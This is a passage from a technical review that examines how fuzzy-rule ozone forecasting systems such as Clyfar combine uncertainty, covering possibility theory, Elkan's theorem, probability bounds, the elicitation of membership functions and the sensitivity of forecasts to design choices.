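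Zadeh's step from "John is young" to a possibility distribution is easier to defend, because the sentence restricts John's age. If 60 doesn't fit "young" at all, anyone who accepts the sentence has to rule it out. Dubois and Prade write this as an inequality: the possibility of each age is at most its membership degree. If nothing else is known about John, they take the highest possibilities the inequality allows. A second statement about John's age could only lower these possibilities, so two statements combine by taking the smaller degree at each age. Mamdani's method takes the larger degree when it joins its rules, so it needs a different justification.

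### Rules that exclude outcomes and rules that support them

Ughetto, Dubois and Prade (1999), in *Implicative and conjunctive fuzzy rules*, distinguish two things an expert can mean by an if-then rule such as "if the wind is breezy, then ozone is at background level". The expert may intend an implicative rule, which is a constraint that excludes high ozone in a breeze. Or the expert may intend a conjunctive rule, which is an example showing only that background ozone does occur in a breeze, without settling whether high ozone can occur too.

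*A new perspective on reasoning with fuzzy rules* sorts cases into examples of a rule, counterexamples to it, and cases irrelevant to it. If the rule is that breezy days have background ozone, a breezy day with background ozone is an example, a breezy day with high ozone is a counterexample, and a calm day is irrelevant. Constraint rules exclude counterexamples, while example rules collect examples.

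Suppose the weather activates a rule to degree *a*, and an ozone reading *u* belongs to the rule's output category to degree *μ*(*u*). The most common constraint rule and Mamdani's example rule then give

constraint: π(*u*) ≤ max(*μ*(*u*), 1 − *a*)

example: δ(*u*) ≥ min(*μ*(*u*), *a*)

Here π is possibility in the usual sense, which limits what may happen. Dubois and Prade call δ "guaranteed possibility", the degree to which evidence shows that an outcome can happen. Constraints combine by the minimum because adding one can only lower π, while examples combine by the maximum because adding one can only raise δ. On this analysis, a Mamdani system such as Clyfar calculates δ. A support of 0.39 for elevated ozone does not set an upper or lower bound on its probability.

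If *a* is 1, both formulas give *μ*(*u*), so the two kinds of rule agree on a day that fits one rule perfectly and the others not at all. Their results differ more as the fit weakens. When no rule applies, constraint rules return 1 for every outcome and example rules return 0. Both results express ignorance, because a π of 1 means that nothing counts against an outcome and a δ of 0 means that nothing supports it. Ughetto and colleagues warn against reading a row of zeros as a claim that every outcome is impossible, which is what the zeros would mean in possibility theory.

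The difference is already large on the day near the tipping point, with 10 cm of snow. Rule 5 has an activation of 0.39 for elevated ozone so, read as a constraint, it limits every other category to 1 − 0.39 = 0.61. Rule 1 has an activation of 0.11 for background ozone, so it limits every other category to 0.89. The table treats the four categories as separate outcomes.

| Ozone level | Example rules (Clyfar's method) | Constraint rules |
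|---|---|---|
| Background | 0.11 | 0.61 |
| Moderate | near 0 | 0.61 |
| Elevated | 0.39 | 0.89 |
| Extreme | 0.08 | 0.61 |

Elevated ozone has the highest value in both columns. But an operator who took Clyfar's 0.08 as an upper bound would give extreme ozone at most an 8% chance, although the rules hardly exclude it. The four categories also cover every outcome, so their probabilities must add up to 1. Clyfar's four values add up to only about 0.58, so they can't all be upper bounds on those probabilities.

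Lawson's two-rule example has the same problem in a simpler form. Neither rule covers extreme ozone, so its value in the output is 0. In a possibility distribution, that means extreme ozone is ruled out, although Lawson remarks that the 0 could represent the system's ignorance. If the two rules were read as constraints, extreme ozone would get min(1 − 0.38, 1 − 0.23) = 0.62.

Whether Clyfar's builders can declare their rules to be constraints depends on how the experts regard exceptions. Ughetto and colleagues treat "the younger someone is, the more certainly they are single" as a constraint, because married children are rare. They treat "the older someone is, the more possible it is that they have been married" as an example rule, because old people who never married are not rare. Clyfar's Rule 1 looks like a constraint, since experts are confident that ozone stays low without snow. Its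 rules for elevated and extreme ozone look more like examples, because the same weather could produce less ozone now that emissions have fallen, and such days would hardly be exceptional.

For mixed knowledge of this kind, Ughetto and colleagues keep two separate curves. Their example is the price of a one-room flat of 31 square meters, 18 minutes from a university. A salesman's rules make prices from $35,000 to $60,000 fully possible and exclude anything below $30,000 or above $65,000. Records of recent sales fully support prices from $43,000 to $50,000 and give no support outside $40,000 to $55,000. A price of $47,000 is therefore possible and supported, $58,000 is possible but unsupported, and $70,000 is excluded. A Mamdani system built on the sales alone would assign 0 to both $58,000 and $70,000.

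Constraint rules can contradict each other. Ughetto and colleagues call a set of them coherent if every input leaves at least one outcome with possibility 1. Clyfar's rules fail this test, since the constraint column in the table peaks at 0.89. Snow of 10 cm counts partly as negligible and partly as sufficient, so Rules 1 and 5 both partly apply and exclude each other's outcomes. Example rules never conflict, because each only adds support. Ughetto and colleagues consider it an advantage that constraints can conflict, because a program can then find the contradiction before anyone uses the system. Dubois and Prade (1996), in *What are fuzzy rules and how to use them*, complained that work on fuzzy control had neglected such checks.

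### Does a low peak mean conflict or ignorance?

If a list of outcomes is complete, one of them must happen. Dubois and Prade therefore require at least one outcome to have possibility 1, and they treat a lower maximum as a sign that the information contradicts itself. Suppose one forecaster is certain to degree 0.8 that ozone will exceed the limit, and another is certain to degree 0.6 that it won't. The first forecast limits the possibility of staying within the limit to 0.2, and the second limits the possibility of exceeding it to 0.4. The maximum is 0.4, so the inconsistency is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Dubois and Prade (2015), in *Inconsistency Management from the Standpoint of Possibilistic Logic*, treat this quantity as central to their logic for uncertain statements. If neither forecaster knew anything, both outcomes would have possibility 1 and the inconsistency would be 0.

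Lawson treats the same quantity as a measure of ignorance, and in 2024 expressed it as the possibility of an extra category called "unsure". Lawson objects that raising the peak to 1 would hide this ignorance, and says that Zadeh's original version of the theory permits a lower peak. Zadeh did describe some of the definitions in the 1978 paper as provisional.

Lawson's reading is more natural for example rules. A low peak means that the rules support nothing strongly, and if no rule applies, the ignorance is 1, as it should be. However, this defense treats the output as δ, and the ignorance has to be calculated from such a curve of support, which doesn't have to reach 1. Lawson also recommends the output to cautious users as an upper bound on probability, but a curve of upper bounds has to reach 1 somewhere.

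Lawson also attributes low peaks either to conditions the system doesn't cover or to conflicting evidence. A single ignorance figure doesn't show which cause is responsible. A forecaster would want to know, because a gap in coverage calls for another rule, whereas a conflict may come from a faulty sensor or a mistake in the existing rules.

### Bounds that cross

Lawson's 2026 paper uses invented forecasts for the six risk categories of the US Storm Prediction Center, which issues outlooks for severe thunderstorms. All the ingredients for severe storms are present in the first forecast, while in the second it is uncertain whether storms will form. The table adds the ordinary necessity of each category.

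| Category | First forecast: possibility | Necessity | Second forecast: possibility | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Marginal | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Slight | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Enhanced | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Moderate | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.50 |
| High | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |

In the first forecast, moderate risk would have a probability of at least 80% and at most 75%. The second forecast is worse. High risk has a possibility of 0, so it can't happen, yet its necessity of 0.5 would make it at least 50% likely. All six categories have that lower bound, so their probabilities would add up to at least 300%, when the total can't exceed 100% because only one category can occur.

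Lawson's switch to conditional necessity addresses only the lower bounds on probability, but the possibilities also fail as upper bounds. The six categories cover every outcome, so the probability that one of them occurs is 1. The possibility of that event is the highest number in the column, which is 0.75 in the first forecast and 0.5 in the second. Both are below 1, so no probability distribution can satisfy either limit.

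### Rescaling and what it loses

The usual repair is to divide every possibility by the highest one. In the first forecast, this gives moderate risk a possibility of 1 and enhanced risk 0.20/0.75 = 0.27, so moderate risk has a necessity of 0.73. This value is Lawson's conditional necessity, which is the ordinary necessity after rescaling. *A modification of the certainty measure to handle subnormal distributions* (1986) instead redefines necessity so that it can never exceed possibility.

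Dividing removes the information about how high the peak was, which is why Lawson reports the ignorance separately. But dividing also leaves every 0 at 0, and reporting the ignorance doesn't fix that. The second forecast becomes 0.6, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, so it is now certain, with a necessity of 1, that the risk will be slight or lower. The forecast completely rules out enhanced, moderate and high risk, even though its ignorance is 0.5. That could mislead the cautious users whom Lawson most wants to help.

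One could instead add the missing amount to every category. The second forecast would become 0.8, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, and the necessity of "slight or lower" would drop to 0.5. In the first forecast, the necessity of moderate risk is 0.55 after adding and 0.73 after dividing. When no rule applies, adding gives every outcome possibility 1, as constraint rules do. Dividing would then require a divisor of 0, which Lawson avoids by requiring at least one possibility above 0. The rules alone don't determine which method is right, but if the missing amount is ignorance, adding seems better, because someone who doesn't know what will happen has no grounds for excluding the worst category.

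Lawson describes conditional necessity as certainty within the situations that the system covers. We can make this precise by adding a seventh case, "the rules don't cover today's weather", with possibility 1, which brings the highest possibility back to 1. If we assume that the rules do cover the weather, we can use possibility theory's numerical rule for new information to remove the seventh case and divide the other six possibilities by the highest of them. This gives Lawson's formula. Without that assumption, all six storm categories are fully possible, because the seventh case is fully possible and any category could occur in it, unless the forecaster has some other reason to trust the rules.

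So the possibility of 0.75 and the conditional necessity of 0.73 aren't a pair of bounds. Treating them as bounds would put the probability of moderate risk between 73% and 75%, a surprisingly narrow range for a system with an ignorance of 0.25. In 2024, Lawson listed a necessity above 0 as invalid for any event with a possibility below 1. The new pair avoids that objection only because the 0.75 comes from the original distribution and the 0.73 from the rescaled one.

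### Percentiles of the area under the curve

Lawson calls the area under Clyfar's output curve a "mass of possibility" and suggests that the percentiles taken from it correspond to reasonable best, average and worst cases. They would be percentiles in the ordinary sense if the curve, divided by its total area, were the probability density of ozone, but that does not follow from possibility theory.

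The expert's range of "40 to 100 ppb, most likely 60" is a favorable test of the area method, because its triangular possibility distribution does peak at 1. Dividing the triangle by its area gives the triangular density, whose 90th percentile is 84.5 ppb. But the possibility of exceeding 84.5 ppb is (100 − 84.5)/40 = 0.39, so other densities that fit the expert's words put up to 39% of the probability above that value. The threshold must be raised to 96 ppb, where the height of the triangle is 0.1, to guarantee that the chance of exceeding it is at most 10%. The area method selects one density from the many allowed, an arbitrary choice that possibility theory was meant to avoid.

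The percentiles can even contradict the distribution they come from. Suppose readings from 50 to 55 ppb have possibility 1, and readings above 55 and up to 105 ppb have possibility 0.2. At most 20% of the probability can then lie above 55 ppb, so the median can't be higher than 55 ppb. But the area under the curve is 5 for the first range and 10 for the second, which is ten times as wide, so the point that divides the total area in half is 67.5 ppb.

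Unlike possibilities, areas also depend on the scale of measurement. For the gas leak of 1 to 100 kg an hour, the 50th percentile of the area is 50.5 kg an hour on a linear scale and 10 kg an hour on a logarithmic one.

For an ordinary possibility distribution, a forecaster can avoid these problems by reading limits directly off the curve, as with the 96 ppb value. This doesn't work for Clyfar's raw output. On the day near the tipping point, its curve never rises above 0.39, so this method would give ozone at most a 39% chance of exceeding 0 ppb.

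## Whether minimum and maximum are sound ways to combine uncertainty

On Lawson's example day, the wind is calm to degree 0.77 and the snow is deep to degree 0.38, so the rule that requires both gets the smaller number, 0.38. A Mamdani system uses only these two degrees, so it would give 0.38 whether the conditions usually occur together or never do. Logicians call this way of combining degrees truth-functional, or compositional, because the degrees of the parts determine the degree of the whole. Taking the maximum for "or" and subtracting from 1 for "not" are also truth-functional.

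In general, the probability of "A and B" can't be calculated from the probabilities of A and B alone. On one toss of a fair coin, "heads", "tails" and "not tails" each have a probability of 0.5. "Heads and tails" has a probability of 0, while "heads and not tails" has a probability of 0.5. No formula that uses only the probabilities of the two parts can give both answers, because those probabilities are the same in each case. The minimum gives 0.5 for both, which is wrong for "heads and tails".

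### Elkan's theorem

Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argued that the usual rules leave fuzzy logic without any real degrees. The theorem in *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (Elkan, 1993) rests on four assumptions about the degree of truth *t*:

*t*(*A* and *B*) = min(*t*(*A*), *t*(*B*))

*t*(*A* or *B*) = max(*t*(*A*), *t*(*B*))

*t*(not *A*) = 1 − *t*(*A*)

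*t*(*A*) = *t*(*B*) whenever *A* and *B* are equivalent in classical logic

It follows that for any two statements *A* and *B*, *t*(*B*) equals either *t*(*A*) or 1 − *t*(*A*). If one statement has degree 0.2, every other statement must have degree 0.2 or 0.8. If one statement is completely false, with degree 0, all the others must have degree 0 or 1, as in classical logic.

The proof compares two ways of writing "if *A*, then *B*". Classical logic treats them as equivalent, because each is false only when *A* is true and *B* is false. With *t*(*A*) = 0.2 and *t*(*B*) = 0.3, they come to

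not (*A* and not *B*): 1 − min(0.2, 0.7) = 0.8

*B* or (not *A* and not *B*): max(0.3, min(0.8, 0.7)) = 0.7

The fourth assumption requires the two results to be equal, so it rules out this pair of degrees. The results also differ whenever *t*(*A*) is below *t*(*B*) and *t*(*B*) is at most 0.5, because the formulas then give 1 − *t*(*A*) and 1 − *t*(*B*). Swapping *A* and *B*, or putting "not" in front of either, gives seven more such cases. Together, the eight cases rule out every pair of degrees except those that are equal or add up to 1.

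The magazine *IEEE Expert* printed a revised version with 15 responses, most of them hostile, as *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (Elkan, Berenji and colleagues, 1994). The main objection was to the fourth assumption. Dubois, Prade and Smets replied that no author in the field had seriously proposed it, and that fuzzy logic keeps only some of the classical equivalences. Zadeh and two other respondents traced the clash to the law of excluded middle, that "*B* or not *B*" is always true. Elkan's first formula is equivalent to "not *A* or *B*", while the second expands to "(not *A* or *B*) and (*B* or not *B*)". In fuzzy logic the extra part has degree max(0.3, 0.7) = 0.7, which gives the second formula its degree of 0.7.

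For a vague word, a degree below 1 is reasonable here. Dubois, Prade and Smets give the example of a person 1.75 m tall, who may be tall to degree 0.5 and not tall to degree 0.5. The theorem therefore shows that fuzzy logic differs from classical logic, which users of fuzzy logic already knew. Dubois and Prade had published a similar result years earlier. Bělohlávek and Klir (2007) later went back over the argument with simpler proofs in *On Elkan's theorems*.

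Elkan replied that someone compiling fuzzy rules might use one of the forbidden equivalences without noticing, which is a real risk. Suppose an expert writes "if the snow is deep, ozone is elevated", and a programmer splits the rule in two, one for deep snow with calm wind and one for deep snow with breezy wind. The split changes nothing in classical logic. But on a day when the snow is deep to degree 0.9 and the wind is calm and breezy to degree 0.5 each, the original rule gives elevated ozone a degree of 0.9, while the split rules give it 0.5. Some rewrites are safe, such as reordering conditions or replacing "not (*A* or *B*)" with "not *A* and not *B*", because those equivalences also hold in fuzzy logic.

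The same effect contributes to Clyfar's ignorance number. In classical logic, "at least one of the six rules applies" is always true, but in Clyfar its value is only 0.39 on the day near the tipping point.

### Why fuzzy controllers work anyway

Elkan agreed that fuzzy controllers work very well, but attributed their success to features other than the minimum and maximum. A typical controller has fewer than 100 rules, often fewer than 20. Its rules link sensor readings directly to settings, and no rule uses another rule's conclusion. Engineers or learning algorithms then adjust the numbers in the rules until the machine performs well. Because the rules are few and direct, they can find the rule responsible for a bad result, and a small change in a number causes only a small change in behavior. This tuning makes up for any arbitrariness in the minimum, so Elkan thought other numerical operations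 would work just as well. The theorem isn't a problem for controllers either, because they don't chain inferences or replace one formula with an equivalent one.

Hamid Berenji of NASA replied that controllers need few rules because they use fuzzy sets, each of which covers a wide range of conditions and blends into its neighbors. He pointed to controllers with several layers, including one for a helicopter. Elkan accepted that blending helps but doubted that it could cut the knowledge a complex system needs by more than a factor of ten. Mamdani, who had built the first fuzzy controller, defended the technology but agreed that industrial success can't validate the theory behind it.

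Clyfar also has few rules and does not chain them, but there are too few high-ozone days to rely on tuning to compensate for a poor choice of "and" operator.

The choice of combination rule matters less when the evidence is one-sided. B. Chandrasekaran, another respondent in Elkan and colleagues, recalled an experiment on Mycin, an early medical expert system that attached a certainty number to each of its rules. Researchers made those numbers much coarser, and Mycin solved the same cases just as well, because its rules supported the right diagnoses strongly and the wrong ones hardly at all. That choice probably matters more in a week when ozone may end up just above or just below the limit.

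### Degrees of truth and degrees of belief

In *Can We Enforce Full Compositionality in Uncertainty Calculi?*, Dubois and Prade blame the dispute on confusing degrees of truth with degrees of belief. A degree of truth describes how well a graded word fits known facts, while a degree of belief describes how sure we are of a statement that is simply true or false. Only degrees of truth can be truth-functional for "and", "or" and "not" all at once.

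Next week's ozone will either pass 70 ppb or not, so "over and not over" must get degree 0, and "over or not over" must get degree 1. If "and" takes the minimum of the two degrees, either "over" or "not over" must have degree 0. If "or" takes the maximum, one of them must have degree 1. A forecaster who uses both rules must therefore be certain whether ozone will pass 70 ppb.

*Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics* argues from ordinary propositional logic that, even when belief has no degrees, belief in an "or" statement can't always be worked out from belief in its parts. Someone who has no idea about last night's weather believes neither "it snowed" nor "it didn't snow", but does believe "it snowed or it didn't". The same person also believes neither "it snowed" nor "it was windy", but in this case doesn't believe "it snowed or it was windy".

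Christopher deSilva and Yianni Attikiouzel gave another example in the 1994 exchange. A plane has crashed, and nobody knows whether a passenger called John Doe survived. If a fuzzy system assigns 0.5 to "John Doe is alive", it also assigns 0.5 to "John Doe is dead" and to "John Doe is both dead and alive". They took this as proof that fuzzy logic fails at ordinary reasoning. On Dubois and Prade's account, the result comes from applying a rule for degrees of truth to a question of belief.

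Each theory of belief can keep one of the simple rules. In probability theory, the number for *A* fixes the number for "not *A*". In possibility theory, the maximum is exact for "or", but the minimum is only an upper bound for "and":

Π(*A* or *B*) = max(Π(*A*), Π(*B*))

Π(*A* and *B*) ≤ min(Π(*A*), Π(*B*))

In the invented Basin forecast, low ozone has possibility 0.4 and a reading over the limit has possibility 0.7. "Low or over" has possibility 0.7, the maximum of the two. "Low and over" has possibility 0, not the minimum of 0.4, because the week's highest reading can't be both. For necessity, the minimum works for "and", but the maximum can be too low for "or". "Low or raised" has necessity 0.3 and "raised or over" has 0.6. Both are true only if ozone is raised, which has necessity 0.3, the minimum of the two. "Over" has necessity 0, so the maximum for "raised" and "over" is 0.3, but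 "raised or over" has necessity 0.6.

Dubois and Prade accuse Cheeseman of wrongly attributing the minimum rule for "and" to possibility theory in general. The rule holds exactly when *A* and *B* concern variables that don't interact, meaning that any combination of their values is as possible as the less possible of the two values. The maximum rule for "or" is exact, but only within a single possibility distribution. If one expert says that a storm has at most a 30% chance of clearing the air, and another says that strong sun has at most a 40% chance of doing so, the chance that one or the other clears it could be as high as 70%.

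Lawson's 0.77 and 0.38 are degrees of truth, because the wind and snow have been measured. Their minimum is therefore a defensible measure of how well the day fits "calm and deep". Next week's wind and snow are unknown, but Clyfar applies its rules separately within each of its 31 weather scenarios, where both have definite values. If calm spells tend to come with deep snow, the scenarios can reflect that link, so the rules don't need to account for it. Clyfar keeps degrees of truth separate from degrees of belief until it treats a rule's activation as a degree of possibility, which is a degree of belief.

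### How far off the minimum can be

Suppose that 0.77 and 0.38 were probabilities, so that out of 100 days 77 were calm and 38 had deep snow. If all the days with deep snow were calm, both conditions would hold on 38 days. But all 23 days that weren't calm could have had deep snow, which leaves only 15 days with both. In general,

max(0, P(*A*) + P(*B*) − 1) ≤ P(*A* and *B*) ≤ min(P(*A*), P(*B*))

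The joint probability can lie anywhere from 0.15 to 0.38, and is 0.77 × 0.38 = 0.29 if the two conditions are independent. Fuzzy logic has a version of "and" that gives each of these three values.

| How the conditions overlap | Matching fuzzy "and" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | Minimum | 0.38 |
| As if independent | Product | 0.29 |
| As little as possible | Sum minus 1, but at least 0 | 0.15 |

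Anyone who reads the results as probabilities and uses one version throughout assumes that every pair of conditions overlaps in the same way. None of the three versions is always right. For example, "deep and deep" should have the same probability as "deep", which only the minimum gives, while "deep and not deep" should have probability 0, which only the last version gives.

The minimum works well for conditions that nearly always occur together. If calm wind and high pressure each had a probability of 0.6 and always coincided, their joint probability would be 0.6, but multiplying would wrongly give 0.36.

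Taking the minimum is also prudent when the conditions together create a danger. High ozone needs both snow and calm wind, so an operator who takes 0.38 as the chance of both can't underestimate it. This remains true if 0.77 and 0.38 are only upper bounds. The drawback is more false alarms, since the true chance might be 0.15.

The minimum can greatly overstate safety when safety depends on several conditions. Suppose a plant is safe only if ten devices all work, and each has a 90% chance of working. The minimum puts the plant's chance of being safe at 90%. The true chance is about 35% if the devices fail independently, and 0 if no two ever fail at the same time.

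The maximum of several events' probabilities is the lowest possible probability that at least one of them happens. If three events each have a probability of 0.3, the chance of at least one is between 0.3 and 0.9, and 0.66 if they are independent. Clyfar's Rule 1 predicts background ozone if snow is negligible, pressure is low or the wind is breezy, so the maximum makes background ozone look as unlikely as possible. Together with the minimum in the other five rules, this pushes the forecast toward a warning. Rules 3 and 5 both predict elevated ozone, one under high pressure and the other under average pressure. Because these cases exclude each other, their probabilities should be added, but Clyfar keeps only the larger number, which pushes the forecast away from a warning.

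Errors grow with the number of conditions. On the day near the tipping point, Rule 5 has conditions with degrees of 0.50, 0.39, 0.95 and 0.88. If these were probabilities, the chance that all four conditions hold could be anywhere from 0 to 0.39, and would be 0.16 if they were independent. Long chains of inference have the same problem. If each of five steps has an 80% chance of being right, the minimum stays at 80%, but the chance that all five are right is 33% if they are independent. Chandrasekaran's team, which built medical expert systems, used only two or three steps. When a problem seemed to need many more, they took it as a sign that they had misunderstood the expert.

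Taking the minimum also discards evidence. With snow at 0.38, the result is 0.38 whether the wind is calm to degree 0.4 or to degree 1, though a forecaster would surely want to distinguish those days.

Elkan's example of ignored evidence was a melon that is red inside with strength 0.5 and green outside with strength 0.8. Fuzzy logic gives "watermelon", defined as red inside and green outside, a strength of 0.5. Elkan thought the strength should be higher because the two signs reinforce each other. Dubois, Prade and Smets found this strange, since "*A* and *B*" can never be more likely than *A* in probability theory either. Ronald Yager proposed a different fuzzy operator that raises the result when both signs are favorable.

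A count of melons shows how both sides can be right. Suppose that 50 of 100 melons are red inside, and that 45 of those have green skin, as do 15 of the other 50. Before anyone looks at the skin, a melon has a 50% chance of being red inside. Once someone sees green skin, that chance rises to 45/60 = 75%, and so does the chance that the melon is a watermelon, with both green skin and red flesh. This joint probability still doesn't exceed that of either part. The minimum stays at 0.5, because a truth-functional rule can't use one condition to revise another.

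### What a Bayesian network would require

A Bayesian network makes this kind of revision possible. It is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those that directly depend on it, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the variables pointing to it. For wind and snow alone, an expert would have to supply three numbers instead of two. Suppose the probability of deep snow is 38%, and the probability of calm wind is 90% when the snow is deep and 69% when it isn't. The overall probability of calm wind is then 77%, as before, and the probability of deep snow and calm wind together is 0.38 × 0.90 ≈ 0.34.

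In a network with more variables, the expert reduces the number of probabilities needed mostly by leaving out arrows. Clyfar's four inputs have 48 combinations of categories, which would need 47 probabilities if each input could depend on all the others. If wind depended only on pressure, and snow only on the season's sunlight, 12 would be enough. The network would still need ozone probabilities for each of the 48 combinations, which is the large table that Clyfar's builders avoided.

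In Elkan and colleagues, Zadeh objected that such independence assumptions tend to be ad hoc and hard to justify. But treating the minimum as a probability also assumes a particular dependence, the same one for every pair. The builder of a network decides about dependence separately for each pair and can check each decision. For wind, snow and pressure, the check requires only weather records, which may be plentiful even in a valley where nobody has measured ozone. Chandrasekaran's team lacked the data for probabilities, so they instead asked experts how they combined particular findings for a particular disease, and wrote a separate rule for each case.

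Engineers who assess the risk of equipment failure sometimes use fuzzy numbers and probability together. *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (Dang, Peterseim and colleagues, 2025) considers a road trip that fails if both the phone and the car fail, where the car fails if its engine or its battery does. With failure probabilities of 0.8 for the phone, 0.1 for the engine and 0.4 for the battery, the car fails with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46, and the trip fails with probability 0.8 × 0.46 = 0.368. If experts disagree about the phone and also consider a failure probability of 0.5 possible to degree 0.7, then a failure probability of 0.5 × 0.46 = 0.23 for the trip is possible to degree 0.7. In this example, the fuzzy degrees express doubt about the probabilities, and the failures combine by the laws of probability.

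Those calculations assume the parts fail independently. Dang and colleagues warn that working up the tree one step at a time gives the wrong result when two branches share a cause, so they calculate the result for the whole tree instead. Suppose the phone and the car each fail exactly when the car battery is dead, which has a probability of 0.4. Multiplying the two failure probabilities gives 0.16, but the true chance that both fail is 0.4, which here equals the minimum of the two probabilities.

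## Whether experts can supply membership functions more reliably than probabilities

In a valley with no ozone record, an expert has to supply the numbers for either a fuzzy system or a probability forecast. Advocates of fuzzy rules say that experts find membership functions easier to give than probabilities, but easier answers aren't necessarily more reliable. A reliable expert should give much the same answer when asked again, and the answers should turn out to be right.

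### What the expert has to supply

Suppose the forecaster in the new valley uses only wind and snow. A fuzzy system could have Lawson's two rules, one for calm wind with deep snow and one for breezy wind. The S-shaped curves for "calm" and "deep" each need a midpoint and a steepness, and "breezy" can be the reverse of "calm". The two ozone categories need one curve each. In the formulas that Dang and colleagues list, a bell-shaped curve needs two numbers, a triangle three and a trapezoid four, so the smallest version of the system needs eight numbers. The builder also has to choose the rules, how to calculate "and", how to merge the rules' results, and how to defuzzify the merged result.

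A probability table for the same two inputs needs six numbers: a threshold wind speed, a threshold snow depth, and the chance of passing 70 ppb in each of the four resulting combinations. The expert could instead give just three percentiles for next week's highest reading, but would have to give new ones every week, whereas the rules and the table can be reused without the expert.

Supplying eight numbers takes about as much work as supplying six, although the table grows much faster as inputs are added. A bigger difference is that each probability can be checked on its own. If the expert gives a 40% chance of passing the limit on calm days with deep snow, a long enough record of such days will show whether 40% was about right. No record could disprove that 9.3 cm of snow is "deep" to degree 0.38, although it could show that the system as a whole forecasts badly.

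### How researchers measure the meaning of a word

*Détermination Automatique des Fonctions d'Appartenance et Interrogation Flexible et Coopérative des Bases* (2020) lists four ways to get a membership function from people. A poll gives Baldwin's share of yes votes. In direct rating, one person states a degree for each depth. In reverse rating, the person names a depth that matches a given degree. In interval estimation, people mark the range that a word covers. In *Exploring Differences in Interpretation of Words Essential in Medical Expert-Patient Communication* (2016), patients, surgeons and physiotherapists marked these ranges by drawing an ellipse on a scale for each of five words describing difficulty.

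These methods can measure different things. If everyone in a poll draws a sharp line between deep and shallow snow, but each at a different depth, the poll produces a smooth curve even though no respondent considers the word vague. *Measurement of Membership Functions*, a review of the field, therefore matches each interpretation of a membership degree with its own methods. Lorkowski and Kreinovich also argue that when people rate their certainty on a scale, such as 7 out of 10 for a degree of 0.7, the rating reflects both how probable they think something is and how much it matters to them.

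Some of the most careful experiments are about words for probability, such as "likely" and "doubtful", because a spinner with a colored sector can show people an exact probability without using numbers. Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986), in *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, asked people which of two probabilities a word described better, and by how much. The membership functions calculated from these answers predicted the same people's judgments in a separate task, which was to choose between two words for one probability. The functions differed widely between people but were stable for each person.

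Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987), in *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*, compared two methods on the same 20 graduate students. The students rated how well a phrase described each of six spinners and also compared the spinners in pairs, with the order of the two tasks counterbalanced across students and sessions. With either method, results from two sessions had an average correlation of 0.86, but the sessions were usually only a day or two apart. The two methods gave curves of similar shape, but direct ratings were higher in 52 of 100 cases and lower in 11. Direct ratings would therefore tend to produce stronger rule activations than comparisons, even with the same expert. The students also ranked the spinners, and the comparisons agreed with these rankings slightly better than the ratings did. But comparing six spinners in pairs takes 15 judgments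 per word, so the same procedure for Clyfar's 15 curves would take 225.

The experiment also tested Zadeh's rule for "very", which squares the membership degree. The more general rule of raising the degree to some power described the effect of "very" for only 7 of the students. No available model described the effect of "rather".

These studies show that people can report consistently what a word means to them, but not that experts can draw Clyfar's curves. Clyfar's curve for "calm" depends on when ozone builds up, not on how consistently a meteorologist uses the word. The evidence also comes from small academic groups. *Membership Functions I* (Chameau and Santamarina, 1987), for example, compared four methods using answers from 22 professors and graduate students.

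### Probability words in forecasts

Lawson reports a possibility between 0.2 and 0.4 as "somewhat possible", so differences in how people understand words affect a fuzzy system's output as well as its inputs. "Possible" is also an awkward word for reporting results. Rapoport and colleagues obtained 40 membership curves for it, two from each student, over probabilities from 32% to 77%. Of these, 22 had a single peak, 6 rose, 3 fell, and 9 had no simple shape. In possibility theory, the curve should be flat, because a fully possible outcome can have any probability.

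Group averages can hide these differences. *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions* (1989) studied 18 expressions in three ways. The results were highly consistent, and "probable" and "likely" had the same meaning. But a forecaster writes for individual readers, whose interpretations may be far from the average.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change tries to solve this by defining its words. In its reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66% and "very likely" at least 90%. Psychologists including David Budescu, one of Wallsten's coauthors, gave readers sentences from the panel's 2007 report and asked what probabilities they were meant to convey. Readers chose numbers much closer to 50% than the definitions allow, even when they could see the definitions. Putting the numbers in the sentence helped, and a later study in 24 countries confirmed this. In an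 experiment with a similar list of seven terms used by US intelligence agencies, readers' interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time without guidance and 66% of the time when the ranges followed the words in brackets. A forecaster who writes "somewhat possible" should therefore add the number, though readers may take it for a probability.

### How much the design choices change the output

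Lawson's example day, with a wind of 1.6 meters per second and 9.3 cm of snow, shows how much the forecast depends on the builder's choices. As before, background ozone is a flat block from 30 to 50 ppb with a height of 0.23, and elevated ozone is a block from 60 to 80 ppb. An S-shaped curve for "deep" with its midpoint at 10 cm gives 9.3 cm a membership of 0.38. The table lists the forecasts in ppb under four defuzzification methods, with one choice changed at a time.

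| Change | Activation for elevated ozone | Center of gravity | Middle of the highest block | 50th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 59 | 70 | 64 | 77 |
| Straight line for "deep", from 5 to 15 cm | 0.43 | 60 | 70 | 65 | 77 |
| Midpoint of "deep" at 9 cm | 0.55 | 61 | 70 | 66 | 77 |
| Midpoint of "deep" at 11 cm | 0.23 | 55 | tie | 50 to 60 | 76 |
| Product for "and" | 0.29 | 57 | 70 | 62 | 76 |
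| Sum minus 1 for "and" | 0.15 | 52 | 40 | 47 | 75 |

The shape of the curve makes little difference, but its position matters a lot. Moving the midpoint by 1 cm, less than the one-inch steps in which volunteers report snow, changes the activation from 0.38 to 0.23 or 0.55, depending on the direction. With the strictest version of "and", background ozone becomes the leading category. The defuzzification method matters most, because changing it alone can move the output anywhere from 59 to 77 ppb, on either side of the limit of 70. The 90th percentile looks stable only because the block for elevated ozone ends at 80 ppb wherever the builder puts the other curves.

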